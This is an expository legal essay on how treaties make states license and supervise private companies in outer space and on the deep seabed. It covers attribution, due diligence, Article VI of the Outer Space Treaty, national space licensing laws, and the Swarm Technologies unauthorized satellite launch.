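# State authorization and supervision of private companies in space and seabed law, and its fit to frontier AI developers

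## How can a treaty between states govern private companies?

Outer space and the deep seabed belong to no state, yet private companies operate in both. They launch and run satellites, and they explore the ocean floor for metals they hope to mine. Because this work takes place outside any state's territory, no government can regulate it in the ordinary way. States have instead agreed to treaties that oblige them to license and supervise the companies connected with them and to answer for those companies to other states. The two main texts that follow this licensing-and-responsibility model are the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and Part XI of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS).

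A treaty can govern private companies only indirectly, because it binds only the states that have accepted it. A mining company is not a party to UNCLOS, but it owes its legal existence to the law of a particular country. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) hears cases about seabed mining in its Seabed Disputes Chamber. The Chamber's advisory opinion on states that sponsor seabed miners, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), explains that treaty rules become effective for companies because states take on obligations and meet them by using their power over companies that have their nationality and are under their control. If a company does damage in space or on the seabed, other states will want to know which government is responsible. Under general international law, usually no government is responsible for the company's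 conduct as such.

### Whose acts count as the state's

The standard statement of that general law is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for codifying international law. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations, relies on them, and in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change it described them as reflecting customary law in many respects. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's.

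International law attributes to a state the conduct of its organs (ministries, courts, legislatures, police) and of those who act as their agents, but not private conduct as such. The International Law Commission pointed out that a broader rule could, in theory, attribute to a state everything done by its nationals, its residents and the companies incorporated there. International law avoids this, partly to confine responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organization and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

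There are narrow exceptions. A private body's conduct counts as the state's when the law empowers that body to exercise governmental authority, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The Court considered how much control is enough when Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, armed rebels whom the United States supported in the 1980s. It held the United States responsible for its own support, and for the contras' acts only in particular instances where it had taken part or given directions. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) concluded from the case that general dependence and support do not justify attribution. An international criminal tribunal later applied a looser test of "overall control" to armed forces in the former Yugoslavia, but that test still required a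 role in planning and supervising military operations, and the tribunal was deciding the guilt of individuals.

A launch licence or a mining permit is far from meeting any of these conditions. A ministry that allows a company to launch a satellite has not instructed it to do so, and a satellite operator does not normally exercise governmental authority. Without a further rule, the state that issued the licence would not be responsible for the operator's mistakes.

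A state can be responsible for its own failure to control private actors, even when their conduct is not attributed to it. The International Court of Justice divided the 1979 seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran into two phases. At first the militants acted as private persons and their conduct was not Iran's, but Iran was responsible for its own officials' failure to protect the embassy or bring the seizure to a prompt end. Then Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. From that point the occupation was an act of the Iranian state, and Iran was responsible for the hostage-taking itself.

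An early example of the first kind of responsibility dates from 1923, when gunmen on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the Greek–Albanian border. The League of Nations consulted jurists, who advised that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it fails to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals.

### Two ways to close the gap

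A treaty can change this position in two ways. First, states may agree to answer for private conduct as if it were their own. The International Law Commission's rules of attribution allow this because they are exhaustive only in the absence of "a specific undertaking or guarantee", which a treaty clause can supply. Second, states may accept a duty to make diligent efforts to control private conduct, without having that conduct attributed to them. Each state then answers for its own performance as a regulator.

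The choice matters most to whoever suffers the harm. If a state has accepted a company's conduct as its own, the injured state has to show what the company did and that the same conduct by a state would have broken the treaty. If the state owes only diligence, the injured state has to show what the other state's ministry or inspectorate failed to do, and that government will hold much of the evidence. If the regulator did its job, the victim may have to bear the loss unless the company itself can pay. Licensing governments, however, have reason to prefer owing only diligence. Few would lightly become the guarantor of every company they license, and a treaty that requires this may attract fewer parties or lead to fewer licences.

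The wording of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty appears to use the first technique. States "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out, though how far that wording goes is disputed. UNCLOS uses the second. Its parties have a "responsibility to ensure" that companies comply, and under Article 139 a state that sponsored a company is not liable for damage from the company's violations if it took all necessary and appropriate measures to secure compliance. ITLOS saw this language as a middle position, for cases where it would be unreasonable to make a state liable for every private violation but unsatisfactory to rely only on the rule that private conduct is not attributable to the state.

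### Result and conduct

The two techniques correspond roughly to the legal distinction between obligations of result and obligations of conduct. Suppose a tannery owner opens a valve and releases chromium into a river, which carries it across a border. If the upstream state had promised that no chromium would cross the border, it has broken its promise, however good its inspectors were. That is an obligation of result. If the state had promised to do what it reasonably could to keep chromium out, it has an obligation of conduct. Whether it kept that promise depends on whether it had rules on tannery waste, whether anyone checked the valve, and how it responded to an earlier high reading. It would be in breach if, for example, its inspector had noticed the valve months earlier and let the matter drop. Due diligence, the usual name for this standard, is a duty to make adequate efforts to prevent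 a harm or breach, which a state can meet even if the harm occurs.

Due diligence requires a state to enforce its laws as well as pass them. In a 2010 judgment about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that states must exercise a certain vigilance in enforcement and in administrative control over public and private operators, including by monitoring them. ITLOS called due diligence "a variable concept" because measures that were once adequate may become inadequate as knowledge and technology advance, and because riskier activities call for a stricter standard. The International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning in 2025 when it found that the standard for protecting the climate system is stringent.

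In that opinion, the Court also rejected the objection that states cannot answer for emissions produced by private companies. It reasoned that states have a duty to regulate private actors, and that what is attributed to a state is its own failure to regulate. It listed granting fossil fuel exploration licences among the state actions that may amount to a wrongful act. Because a state organ issues the licence, no special rule of attribution is needed. Harro van Asselt, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, concludes that private conduct is therefore relevant both to what states' obligations are and to whether states have met them.

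Obligations of result and obligations of conduct are harder to separate than the tannery example suggests. The Court said in the same opinion that the distinction is "not necessarily an impermeable one", and that neither kind of obligation is inherently more demanding. The International Law Commission gives the example of Mr Colozza, whom an Italian court tried and sentenced in his absence and without actual notice. The European Court of Human Rights treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but decided the case by asking what more Italy could have done. Duties to license and supervise companies similarly mix the two, since a company either holds a licence or does not, but the adequacy of its supervision is a matter of degree.

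Under Article 14 of the articles on state responsibility, as the International Law Commission adopted them, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. On a strict reading, a state whose only duty was prevention could supervise badly for years without a breach, as long as the event never occurred. In 2025 the International Court of Justice took a broader view, at least in general terms. It said that responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to the state "whether the act causes harm or not", and that causation matters for reparation. The two positions are probably compatible, since much depends on how the particular duty is worded. But a treaty that separately requires a licence and continuing supervision avoids the difficulty, because an unlicensed launch is then a breach on the day it happens, even if nothing goes wrong.

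Due diligence is still unsettled as a general concept. The International Law Commission took it up as a topic in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025). Commenting on her first report, fellow member Mario Oyarzábal traced reasonableness, foreseeability and state control back to the late nineteenth century, and noted that an earlier International Law Association study group had given up because it lacked a method that worked across different fields (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026). He left open whether due diligence is basically about territory and relations between neighbours, as the older cases on cross-border harm suggest, or about how states should conduct themselves generally. He warned that a strictly territorial conception fits the global commons badly. This matters in practice for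 space and the seabed, where the state has no territory to control and treaties have to specify some other connection between the state and the activity.

### Two places without a sovereign

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty or any other means. No state can therefore govern an orbit as it governs a port. Private activity in space was already foreseeable in 1967, since AT&T's communications satellite Telstar had flown five years earlier, and Article VI expressly covers non-governmental entities. It requires their activities to have authorization, meaning a state's prior permission, and continuing supervision, meaning that the state monitors the activity until it ends and acts on what it finds. Article VI assigns both tasks to "the appropriate State Party", a phrase that needs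 some interpretation.

The seabed regime covers the seabed, ocean floor and subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction, which UNCLOS calls the Area. Articles 136 and 137, in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, make the Area and its resources the common heritage of mankind. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of it, and no state or company may appropriate any part. Rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the International Seabed Authority (ISA) acts. Here too the drafters expected companies to take part. Mining consortia were testing ways to lift metal-bearing nodules from the deep ocean during the negotiations, and Article 139 extends to "natural or juridical persons" (individuals and companies) if they have the nationality of a party or if a party or its nationals effectively control them. A state's link to a company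 therefore rests on nationality or control, rather than on territory as it does on land.

Industrialized states objected to the mining terms in Part XI of UNCLOS, and a 1994 Implementation Agreement revised them before UNCLOS came into force that November. Parties read Part XI and the Agreement together as one instrument, and the Agreement prevails where they conflict. UNCLOS now has 172 parties, but the United States has not joined.

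### The chain from treaty to company

In both settings the treaty reaches the company through a chain of five links.

1. **Treaty duty.** States accept an international obligation concerning private activity. A state outside the treaty has not accepted it, and neither have the companies that depend on that state alone.
2. **National law.** Each state gives its officials power over the companies, usually by statute. A state cannot excuse itself by pointing to a gap in its own law, since the International Law Commission treats internal law as no justification for failing to perform a treaty.
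3. **Licence.** An official decides whether a particular company may carry out a particular activity, and on what conditions. The treaty's general terms become specific here, or fail to.
4. **Supervision.** The state checks what the company does after it has the licence and steps in when something is wrong. This link needs staff, information and some willingness to act against a business that the government may also be promoting.
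5. **International answerability.** Other states can hold the licensing state to account if it has not done its part or, under a stricter treaty, if the company has caused harm.

The links depend on one another. A good statute achieves little if nobody inspects, and inspectors have nothing to enforce if the licence contains no useful conditions. The fifth link is meant to give governments a reason to maintain the other four. It is weakest where damage falls on a place that belongs to nobody, because no state is the obvious claimant. In 2025 the International Court of Justice eased that problem for one class of harm when it held that every state has a legal interest in the duties that protect the climate system from greenhouse gas emissions.

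Seabed mining also requires a contract between the company and the ISA. The company needs a sponsoring state, an UNCLOS party that vouches for it and must ensure that it complies, and the ISA must approve its proposed work. Once the contract is signed, the company becomes a contractor, bound directly to an international body as well as by its sponsor's law. Under Article 153, the ISA controls activities in the Area and the sponsoring state assists, a role that ITLOS described as subordinate. Space law has no equivalent body, and a satellite operator's only licence comes from a national government.

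## What does Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty require of states?

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out, and "for assuring that national activities are carried out in conformity" with the treaty. Non-governmental activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party to the Treaty". When an international organization carries out activities in space, the organization and those of its members that have joined the treaty share responsibility for compliance. The treaty does not define any of the quoted phrases.

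### How companies got into the treaty

The wording of Article VI came out of a disagreement over whether companies should be in space. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) describes how the Soviet Union wanted to keep private business out, while the United States did not want the law to rule it out. The question was not yet urgent, since only a handful of governments could afford to reach orbit. Even the United States, when it prepared for commercial satellite communications, set up a monopoly under close government direction, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat). The two sides settled on a formula von der Dunk sums up as "private activity but public responsibility", meaning that companies could operate in space but some state would always have to answer for them.

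The formula first appeared as the fifth principle of the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963), a resolution without the binding force of a treaty. When a UN subcommittee began negotiating the treaty in the summer of 1966, the Soviet draft repeated the principle almost word for word, while the American draft had no equivalent. Dembling and Arons, both NASA lawyers, report in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (1967) that the American delegate readily accepted the Soviet text with one change, from "nongovernmental bodies corporate" to "nongovernmental entities", and that debate on the first two sentences ended there.

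Delegates focused instead on international organizations. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Seventy-First Meeting* (1966), the British delegate complained that the sentence about these organizations was "of uncertain effect in its present context". The negotiating record therefore contains very little about the sentence that lawyers have argued over since.

The Soviet lawyers Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov wrote in a textbook that a state's decision to permit private space companies is its internal affair, but that international responsibility for all its activities in space "rests entirely with the state". Jack Wright Nelson quotes the textbook in *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025).

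### What the words cover

The term "non-governmental entities" covers more than companies. Dembling and Arons explain that the word "corporate" did not adequately describe the group, and they presumed that Article VI would also apply to international non-governmental organizations. A university that flies a student-built satellite is in the same legal position as a commercial operator.

"National activities" is harder to interpret, and von der Dunk found scholars divided over it. Some take the phrase to mean the activities of a state's nationals, including its companies. Others apply a test from Article VII, which covers liability for damage, and treat an activity as national if the state is a launching state. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. This test would put responsibility and liability on the same states,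 but it works badly when a company buys a satellite already in orbit. The buyer's home state had no part in the launch, so it would not be responsible for what the company did with the satellite.

The remaining view ties "national activities" to jurisdiction. A state is responsible for activities over which it has legal power because they take place from its territory, its nationals conduct them, or the satellite is on its register. Von der Dunk notes that the 1979 Moon Agreement, which few states have joined, refers to entities "under their jurisdiction", and that a 1982 UN resolution on satellite broadcasting does much the same. The approach also makes some practical sense, since a state can hardly supervise activities it has no power to control.

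The treaty does not specify what form "authorization" must take. Dembling and Arons thought that it required states to impose "a certain minimum of licensing" and to enforce compliance with government regulations. They gave Comsat, which federal agencies regulated under statute, as the obvious example.

"Continuing supervision" requires a state at least to keep overseeing a company after licensing it, but how much oversight it requires is unclear. In *Authorization of Space Activities*, Aoki, Jah and Hobe give separate accounts of the duty, and Moriba Jah's is the strictest. He reads it to mean that all private activity in space must be supervised at all times, and he is certain that no government can do this, especially as the number of satellites grows. He proposes refusing authorization to operators that will not share the data a supervisor needs. If Jah is right about the standard, every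 state with a private space industry is in breach. A more moderate reading treats supervision as a matter of due diligence. A regulator would not have to watch every manoeuvre, but it would need some way to find out if a satellite stopped complying with its licence.

Most of the treaty's other articles set rules only for states, which may not, for example, place nuclear weapons in orbit or harmfully contaminate celestial bodies. The duty to assure conformity requires each state to keep its companies within the same limits.

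### Whose breach is it?

Suppose a company packs live microbes on a lunar lander but tells its regulator that the cargo is sterile. The lander crashes and contaminates ground that another country's scientists were studying, badly enough to violate the treaty's rule on harmful contamination. The regulator had made every check that could reasonably be expected. Has the company's home state broken the treaty?

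Bin Cheng, whose interpretation of Article VI most space lawyers follow, held in *The 1967 Space Treaty* (1997) that the parties take on direct responsibility for their national activities. On this view, when a private body does something that would break the treaty if a state did it, its home state is itself in breach, however careful the regulator was. Cheng called this result "almost revolutionary". *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) explains his reasoning. A clause that obliges states to ensure private compliance, like the one in UNCLOS, normally creates only a duty of diligence. Article VI has such a clause, but the drafters put another clause before it, joined by "and", which makes states responsible for the activities themselves. Cheng concluded that the extra clause must add something. He argued that if "national activities" covered only what private bodies do on a state's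 behalf, the article would merely repeat the general law of attribution.

In a 2010 book, the Canadian diplomat Curtis Schmeichel argued that Article VI does not automatically treat private conduct in space as the state's own. He applied the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codified the rules for interpreting treaties in 1969, and complained that earlier writers had rarely explained their method. He read "national activities" as "activities of the nation", because "national appropriation" in Article II refers to acts of states and Article IX distinguishes what a state plans from what "its nationals" plan. He also thought a short treaty of basic principles was an unlikely place for a dramatic departure from general law, especially one that the negotiators barely discussed. On his reading, private conduct would count as the state's only under the ordinary rules, for instance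 where the state directed it. For other private conduct, the state would answer only for its own failures to authorize and supervise.

In Nelson's summary, Steven Bartz adds that the word "national" appears only in the opening sentence, while the sentence on authorization has only "activities". He takes this to mean that states are responsible for governmental activities and have only procedural duties regarding private ones.

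The wording alone does not settle whether "national activities" means the activities of nationals. Scholars who think it does cite Article IX, but Schmeichel cites the same article for the opposite conclusion. Cheng's point about redundancy is weaker than it first appears, because Article VI would add something to general law even without his reading. States have no general duty to license private activity, and the sentence on authorization creates one. But Schmeichel has to explain why the drafters expressly mentioned non-governmental entities in the sentence on responsibility, and the history is against him, because the Soviet Union accepted private spaceflight in return for that clause. Stotler thinks that Schmeichel follows the Vienna Convention more closely, but that the Convention also allows interpreters to consider the history and older maxims such as the one against redundancy.

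Supporters of Cheng's reading also rely on state practice. Stotler cites New Zealand's requirement that its nationals obtain permits for launches overseas, and a 2013 General Assembly resolution that extends authorization to nearly everything under a state's jurisdiction. This practice shows that governments accept a broad duty to license. It is weaker evidence on attribution, because a government would need much the same statute to comply with the authorization sentence under Schmeichel's reading. Better evidence would be a case in which a government supervised a company properly and still accepted the company's breach as its own, but Stotler's examples include no such case.

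Nelson doubts that the choice makes much difference to outcomes. The obvious objection to Schmeichel and Bartz is that if the conformity duty covers only governmental activities, the treaty's limits may not apply to private ones at all, and private providers now account for about 70% of launches. Nelson replies that a state still could not lawfully authorize what the treaty forbids it to do itself, and that a state which overlooked a weapons test on the Moon would be accused of failing to supervise. This reply is persuasive when the government is careless or complicit, but it does not cover the case of the hidden microbes, where the regulator did its job and the company lied. In that case the injured state has a claim under Cheng's reading but may have none under Schmeichel's.

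Cheng's reading also has drawbacks. Melissa Durkee, a law professor, argues that if private missions count as national ones, a company that publicly asserts a legal rule and acts on it can help make international law while its government stays silent. Stotler finds this alarming because a few rich Western firms dominate the industry. He also worries about war, since SpaceX's Starlink satellites have supported Ukraine's forces and a Russian diplomat has warned that commercial satellites used this way may become legitimate targets. For similar reasons, Gutzman argues that a state whose companies sell satellite services to a country at war should not become a belligerent as readily as the plain text of Article VI might suggest. These are reasons to limit what attribution under Article VI is used for, but they do not show that the drafters meant something else, and a prudent government would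 still plan on the assumption that Cheng was right.

### Does every activity need a licence?

American lawyers have also asked what legal effect Article VI has inside the United States. US courts can apply a self-executing treaty directly, but other treaties need a statute first. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not by itself bind Texas courts. Laura Montgomery, a former space lawyer at the Federal Aviation Administration, told Congress in 2017 that Article VI is not self-executing. She argued that it leaves Congress to decide which activities need authorization, so an agency may not block a private mission merely because no law yet provides for supervising it. She also argued that the article does not require a licence for everything a private person does in space.

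Her point about agencies is strong because Article VI does not name a regulator or give anyone power to refuse a launch. But it concerns only American law, and other states can hold the United States to the treaty whether or not Congress has acted. Setsuko Aoki similarly says in her contribution to *Authorization of Space Activities* that the national state is responsible for private wrongdoing in space, whatever its space law contains.

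The claim that some activities need no authorization is harder to reconcile with the text, which refers to "the activities of non-governmental entities" without exception. Dembling and Arons, who had no reason to exaggerate their own government's obligations, wrote in 1967 that the treaty would prohibit "strictly private, unregulated activity" even once private spaceflight became commonplace. Montgomery has a point about trivial acts, since nobody supposes that a space tourist needs a permit to take a photograph. A general permission with conditions for a class of low-risk activities could probably count as authorization, if someone supervised those activities. A government with no rules at all for an activity such as private mining on the Moon has a weaker case that it complies with Article VI.

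Stotler reports that in 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, alluded to worries about authorization, supervision and possible responsibility as one reason regulation of newer activities was progressing slowly.

### Which state is "appropriate"?

The 1963 declaration assigned authorization to "the State concerned", while the treaty assigns it to "the appropriate State Party". Von der Dunk regards the change as unfortunate, because the older phrase pointed fairly clearly to a state that bore responsibility. The new phrase is singular, which suggests that someone has to choose among several states. The drafters may not have intended this, since Dembling and Arons still wrote "the State concerned" when they described the finished article.

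Even an ordinary commercial arrangement can cause difficulty. Suppose a Japanese leasing firm owns a communications satellite that a Canadian company operates from a control centre in Norway. The Canadian company bought the launch, which an American company carried out from New Zealand.

| State | Connection | Legal power over the satellite's operation | Launching state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Operator's nationality | Yes, over the company | If the company's purchase of the launch counts as the state's |
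| Norway | Control centre | Yes, over activity on its territory | No |
| Japan | Owner's nationality | Over the owner, and so only indirectly | Probably not |
| United States | Launch company's nationality | Little once the satellite has separated from the rocket | If the company's launch counts as the state's |
| New Zealand | Launch site | Little once the satellite has separated from the rocket | Yes |

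If jurisdiction is the test, Canada and Norway are both responsible for how the satellite operates. Cheng would have looked for the state with the strongest jurisdictional link. Von der Dunk lists other proposals, under which the responsible state would be the launching state, the state most closely involved, or the state from whose territory the activity is mainly conducted. For this satellite, those could be three different states. Canada is probably the best choice, because it can give orders to the company that makes the decisions, though it would need Norway's help to inspect the control room.

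The treaty has no procedure for making that choice. Von der Dunk observes that states which have passed space laws have treated themselves as appropriate. The Canadian company may therefore need two licences, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. It would be worse if Canada and Norway each assumed that the other was supervising the satellite. If a Brazilian company later bought the satellite in orbit and ran it from São Paulo, Brazil would become the obvious supervisor, even though it had never reviewed the satellite's design or launch. Gutzman points out that mergers and buyouts can similarly increase the number of states responsible for a single company.

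### Damage and the launching state

New Zealand could still be liable for damage the satellite causes after that sale. Article VI concerns responsibility for breaches of international law, while Article VII makes launching states liable to pay for damage, which can arise without any breach. The distinction is less clear in the treaty's French and Spanish texts, which use one word for both responsibility and liability.

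The 1972 Liability Convention fills in the details of Article VII. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. For damage in space, the launching state is liable only if the damage was its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible. If several launching states are liable together, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. According to the United Nations record of the 1966 negotiations, India would accept Article VII only if "internationally" liable meant "absolutely" liable, and other delegations preferred to leave the point to a later convention.

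A launching state always remains one. In the example, New Zealand would lose practical control of the satellite within minutes of launch but would still be liable if it fell on a town fifteen years later. Von der Dunk suggests two ways to narrow this gap between liability and control. The launch contract can require the operator to reimburse the state, or the state can insist on registering the satellite, which preserves its jurisdiction over it.

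He also finds the categories uncertain, because it is unclear whether a state "launches" or "procures" a launch when only its companies do so. The United Kingdom once interpreted procurement so broadly that critics feared a bank would need a space licence to finance a satellite. Launch territory is the most reliable test, because only a state can have territory. For decades this seemed to guarantee at least one liable state for every private launch, until the Sea Launch consortium began launching rockets from a platform on the high seas, outside any state's territory.

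No international court has decided between Cheng's reading and Schmeichel's or ruled on which state counts as "appropriate", and the Outer Space Treaty has no tribunal of its own. In *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) proposes regular meetings of the treaty's parties, where they could agree on what its terms mean.

The best-known claim under the Liability Convention was settled without a tribunal and involved no company. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million without admitting liability. Liability for fault in orbit is even less tested. When a working satellite of the American company Iridium collided with a dead Russian one in 2009, neither government brought a claim under the Convention.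 Sandler considers fault essentially impossible to prove in such a case, because states have not agreed on what a careful operator would do.

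## How do national space laws license and supervise companies?

The space lawyer Stephan Hobe, writing in the collection by Aoki and colleagues, counts about 25 countries that have passed space laws to carry out their duties under Article VI. Each country has its own licence requirements, and the laws also differ in whom they cover.

### Who needs a licence

Britain licenses space activities under two statutes. The Outer Space Act 1986 covers British nationals and companies that launch or operate satellites from abroad or buy a foreign launch, and the Space Industry Act 2018 covers activities carried out from the United Kingdom. A company that controls a satellite from Surrey after an American launch may need a licence under each, though the Civil Aviation Authority handles both.

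France's 2008 law also requires approval to transfer control of a satellite in orbit. Japan's 2016 act covers satellites controlled from a ground facility in Japan, so it does not apply to a Japanese company that controls its satellite from a station abroad.

The United States has no general space licence. Congress assigned the licensing of launch and re-entry to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), radio transmissions to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and imaging of the Earth from space to the Department of Commerce, where an office within the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has issued the licences.

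| Country | What triggers a licence | Who reviews safety | Insurance and indemnity | Reporting and inspection | Suspension and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Launch or re-entry from US territory or by US citizens anywhere; radio use; imaging of the Earth | FAA for launch; FCC for debris and collision risk | Launch company insures against the probable maximum loss, up to $500 million for outside parties; no general insurance duty in orbit | FAA inspectors at launch; yearly filings to the FCC and Commerce | Suspension, revocation, civil fines |
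| United Kingdom | Activities from the UK, and those of its nationals and companies abroad | Civil Aviation Authority | Insurance, commonly €60 million; operator indemnifies the government up to a cap | Licence conditions can require reports and open facilities to inspectors | Suspension, binding directions, fines; prison possible under the 2018 Act |
| France | Launch, return, control in orbit and transfer of control | The space agency CNES, for the minister | Operator covers claims up to a cap of €50–70 million; the state guarantees most claims above it | Sworn officers can enter premises | Withdrawal; €200,000 fine |
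| Luxembourg | Space resource missions (2017 law); other space activities (2020 law) | The minister, with the national space agency | Operator bears liability and must show it has the means | Ministerial supervision | Withdrawal; up to five years' prison for an unauthorized resource mission |
| Japan | Launch from Japan; satellite control from a facility in Japan | Cabinet Office | Launch companies insure; the state covers a further layer | Cabinet Office can demand reports and enter premises | Revocation; up to three years' prison |
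| New Zealand | Launches and payloads from New Zealand, and those of its nationals overseas | The minister, advised by the national space agency | Minister can require insurance and an indemnity | Licence conditions; enforcement officers | Suspension, revocation; fines up to NZ$250,000 for companies |

The insurance rules exist because a launching state's liability to other states is unlimited. Governments pass part of that liability on to the company, and most have concluded that they can't pass on all of it. Britain used to require an unlimited indemnity, which operators said they could neither insure nor explain to investors, and in 2015 Parliament allowed a cap. In all these countries, taxpayers would probably cover the remaining cost of the worst accidents.

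China licenses space launches under ministerial rules rather than a general space statute. Interim measures of 2002 require a licence for civilian launches from Chinese territory and for launches abroad of satellites owned by Chinese persons. Applicants must file nine months before the planned launch and insure against damage to third parties. The defence-industry regulator, SASTIND, runs the process, and in 2019 it and the military's equipment department jointly set rules for private rocket companies. Much less is known about enforcement, because the agencies publish few decisions and a company that depends on state launch sites and state investors may get instructions in ways that no published measure describes.

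### One satellite through the American system

Suppose a company in Colorado wants to sell pictures of farmland from a single small satellite. It applies first to the Department of Commerce, whose staff check whether foreign companies already sell similar pictures. If they do, the licence carries few conditions, but if the camera can do something new, the Pentagon may ask for temporary limits on its use.

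The company also needs the FCC's permission to transmit. Its application sets out the satellite's frequencies and orbit, the risk of collision, and a plan for disposing of the satellite. The rocket company is responsible for getting a launch license from the FAA. The FAA also consults other departments and reviews the cargo for dangers to public safety, national security, foreign policy and international obligations, but it does not review what the FCC and Commerce already regulate.

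All of this is authorization, which ends before launch. The satellite is supervised most closely during the launch itself, when FAA inspectors can attend and the agency checks small departures from the licence. In 2024 the FAA proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 over two launches in 2023, alleging that the company had used a control room and a fuel depot that the agency had not yet approved.

Once the satellite separates from the rocket, the FAA has no further role. Each year the Colorado company sends the FCC a report and certifies to Commerce that it is complying with its licence. It has to ask before changing its orbit or frequencies. The US military tracks the satellite by radar and warns the company of close approaches, but the company decides whether to move. At the end of the mission, the company carries out its disposal plan and reports the result. If it fails to follow the plan, the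 FCC can punish it afterwards, as it did in 2023 when it fined the broadcaster Dish $150,000 over an old satellite.

There is some continuing supervision, but most of it consists of the company's own reports. Radar can show that a satellite is in the wrong orbit, but not how much fuel is left for disposal or what the camera is pointing at. Constant oversight of the kind Moriba Jah demands is unlikely soon, and the American system doesn't meet even a much milder standard, because the agencies with the legal powers depend on others to tell them what is happening in orbit.

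Britain's 1986 Act gives officials broader powers on paper. A licence can require advance approval for any departure from the planned orbit, and the minister can order an operator to stop an activity or dispose of a satellite. If the operator refuses, a magistrate can issue a warrant for the government to act directly. Using these powers effectively still depends on someone noticing the problem.

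### Swarm Technologies

In 2017 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, applied to the FCC for an experimental radio licence to test four prototype satellites it had built to relay data from sensors in remote places. The satellites, called SpaceBEEs, were each about 10 centimetres square and less than 3 centimetres thick.

In December 2017 the FCC refused Swarm's application because the satellites were so small that other operators might not be able to judge when to avoid them. The military's tracking network could reliably follow only objects of about 10 centimetres or more in every dimension. Swarm had fitted radar reflectors and a GPS device to report each satellite's position, but the reflectors worked only at some radar frequencies, and the GPS reports would stop if the satellite failed.

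A launch broker had already arranged places for the satellites on an Indian rocket. On 12 January 2018, a month after the refusal, India's space agency launched them along with more than two dozen others. Swarm exchanged signals with them from ground stations in the state of Georgia for over a week. The story became public in March, and the FCC withdrew its permission for Swarm's next satellites, which were due to launch in April. FCC investigators also found that the company had tested radio equipment on weather balloons without a licence.

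Swarm settled in December 2018. It admitted the violations, paid $900,000, and agreed to follow a five-year compliance plan and notify the FCC before future launches. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly doubted that the sum would deter anyone and thought the bad publicity was more likely to. Swarm raised $25 million from investors the following month, which supports his doubt about the fine. In 2019, after further work on tracking, the FCC approved a network of 150 satellites, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

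This is the clearest known case of a private operator going to space after its own government had refused permission. The American regulator, the FCC, had examined the risk and reached a decision, but nobody at the launch site was responsible for checking what it had decided. India, as a launching state, would have been liable for any damage. The FCC later warned satellite companies and launch brokers to have their licences in place before putting anything on a rocket, which moved part of the checking to private businesses.

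The FCC had jurisdiction only because the satellites carried radios. An American company that launched an object without a radio or camera on a foreign government's rocket might have needed no American licence.

### Missions that no American agency clearly licenses

The same division of labour leaves gaps for newer kinds of mission. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists manufacturing and computing in orbit, satellite servicing, work on the Moon and inhabited commercial stations as largely outside existing legislation. A servicing craft needs a launch licence and a radio licence, but no statute makes an agency responsible for deciding whether it may approach and take hold of another satellite.

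Agencies have authorized some missions by stretching their existing powers. In 2016, the FAA used its cargo review to clear a Moon landing by the company Moon Express after consulting other departments, though the mission never flew. The FCC licensed the servicing craft that docked with an ageing Intelsat satellite in 2020. Companies get a form of permission this way, but the FAA has no power over a lander once it is on its way, and the FCC's expertise is in radio.

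In July 2026, the FCC approved the first satellite of Reflect Orbital, a company that plans to sell sunlight at night by reflecting it from orbit. Wall (2026), in *Reflect Orbital just got permission to launch its 1st space mirror*, reports that tens of thousands more mirrors could follow within ten years. Zoe Lofgren (2026), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on Space Commerce's Mission Authorization* that the FCC had called concerns about the satellite's purpose outside its jurisdiction, and that no federal agency has statutory authority over such missions. The satellite was therefore licensed without any agency being responsible for deciding whether lighting up the ground at night was acceptable.

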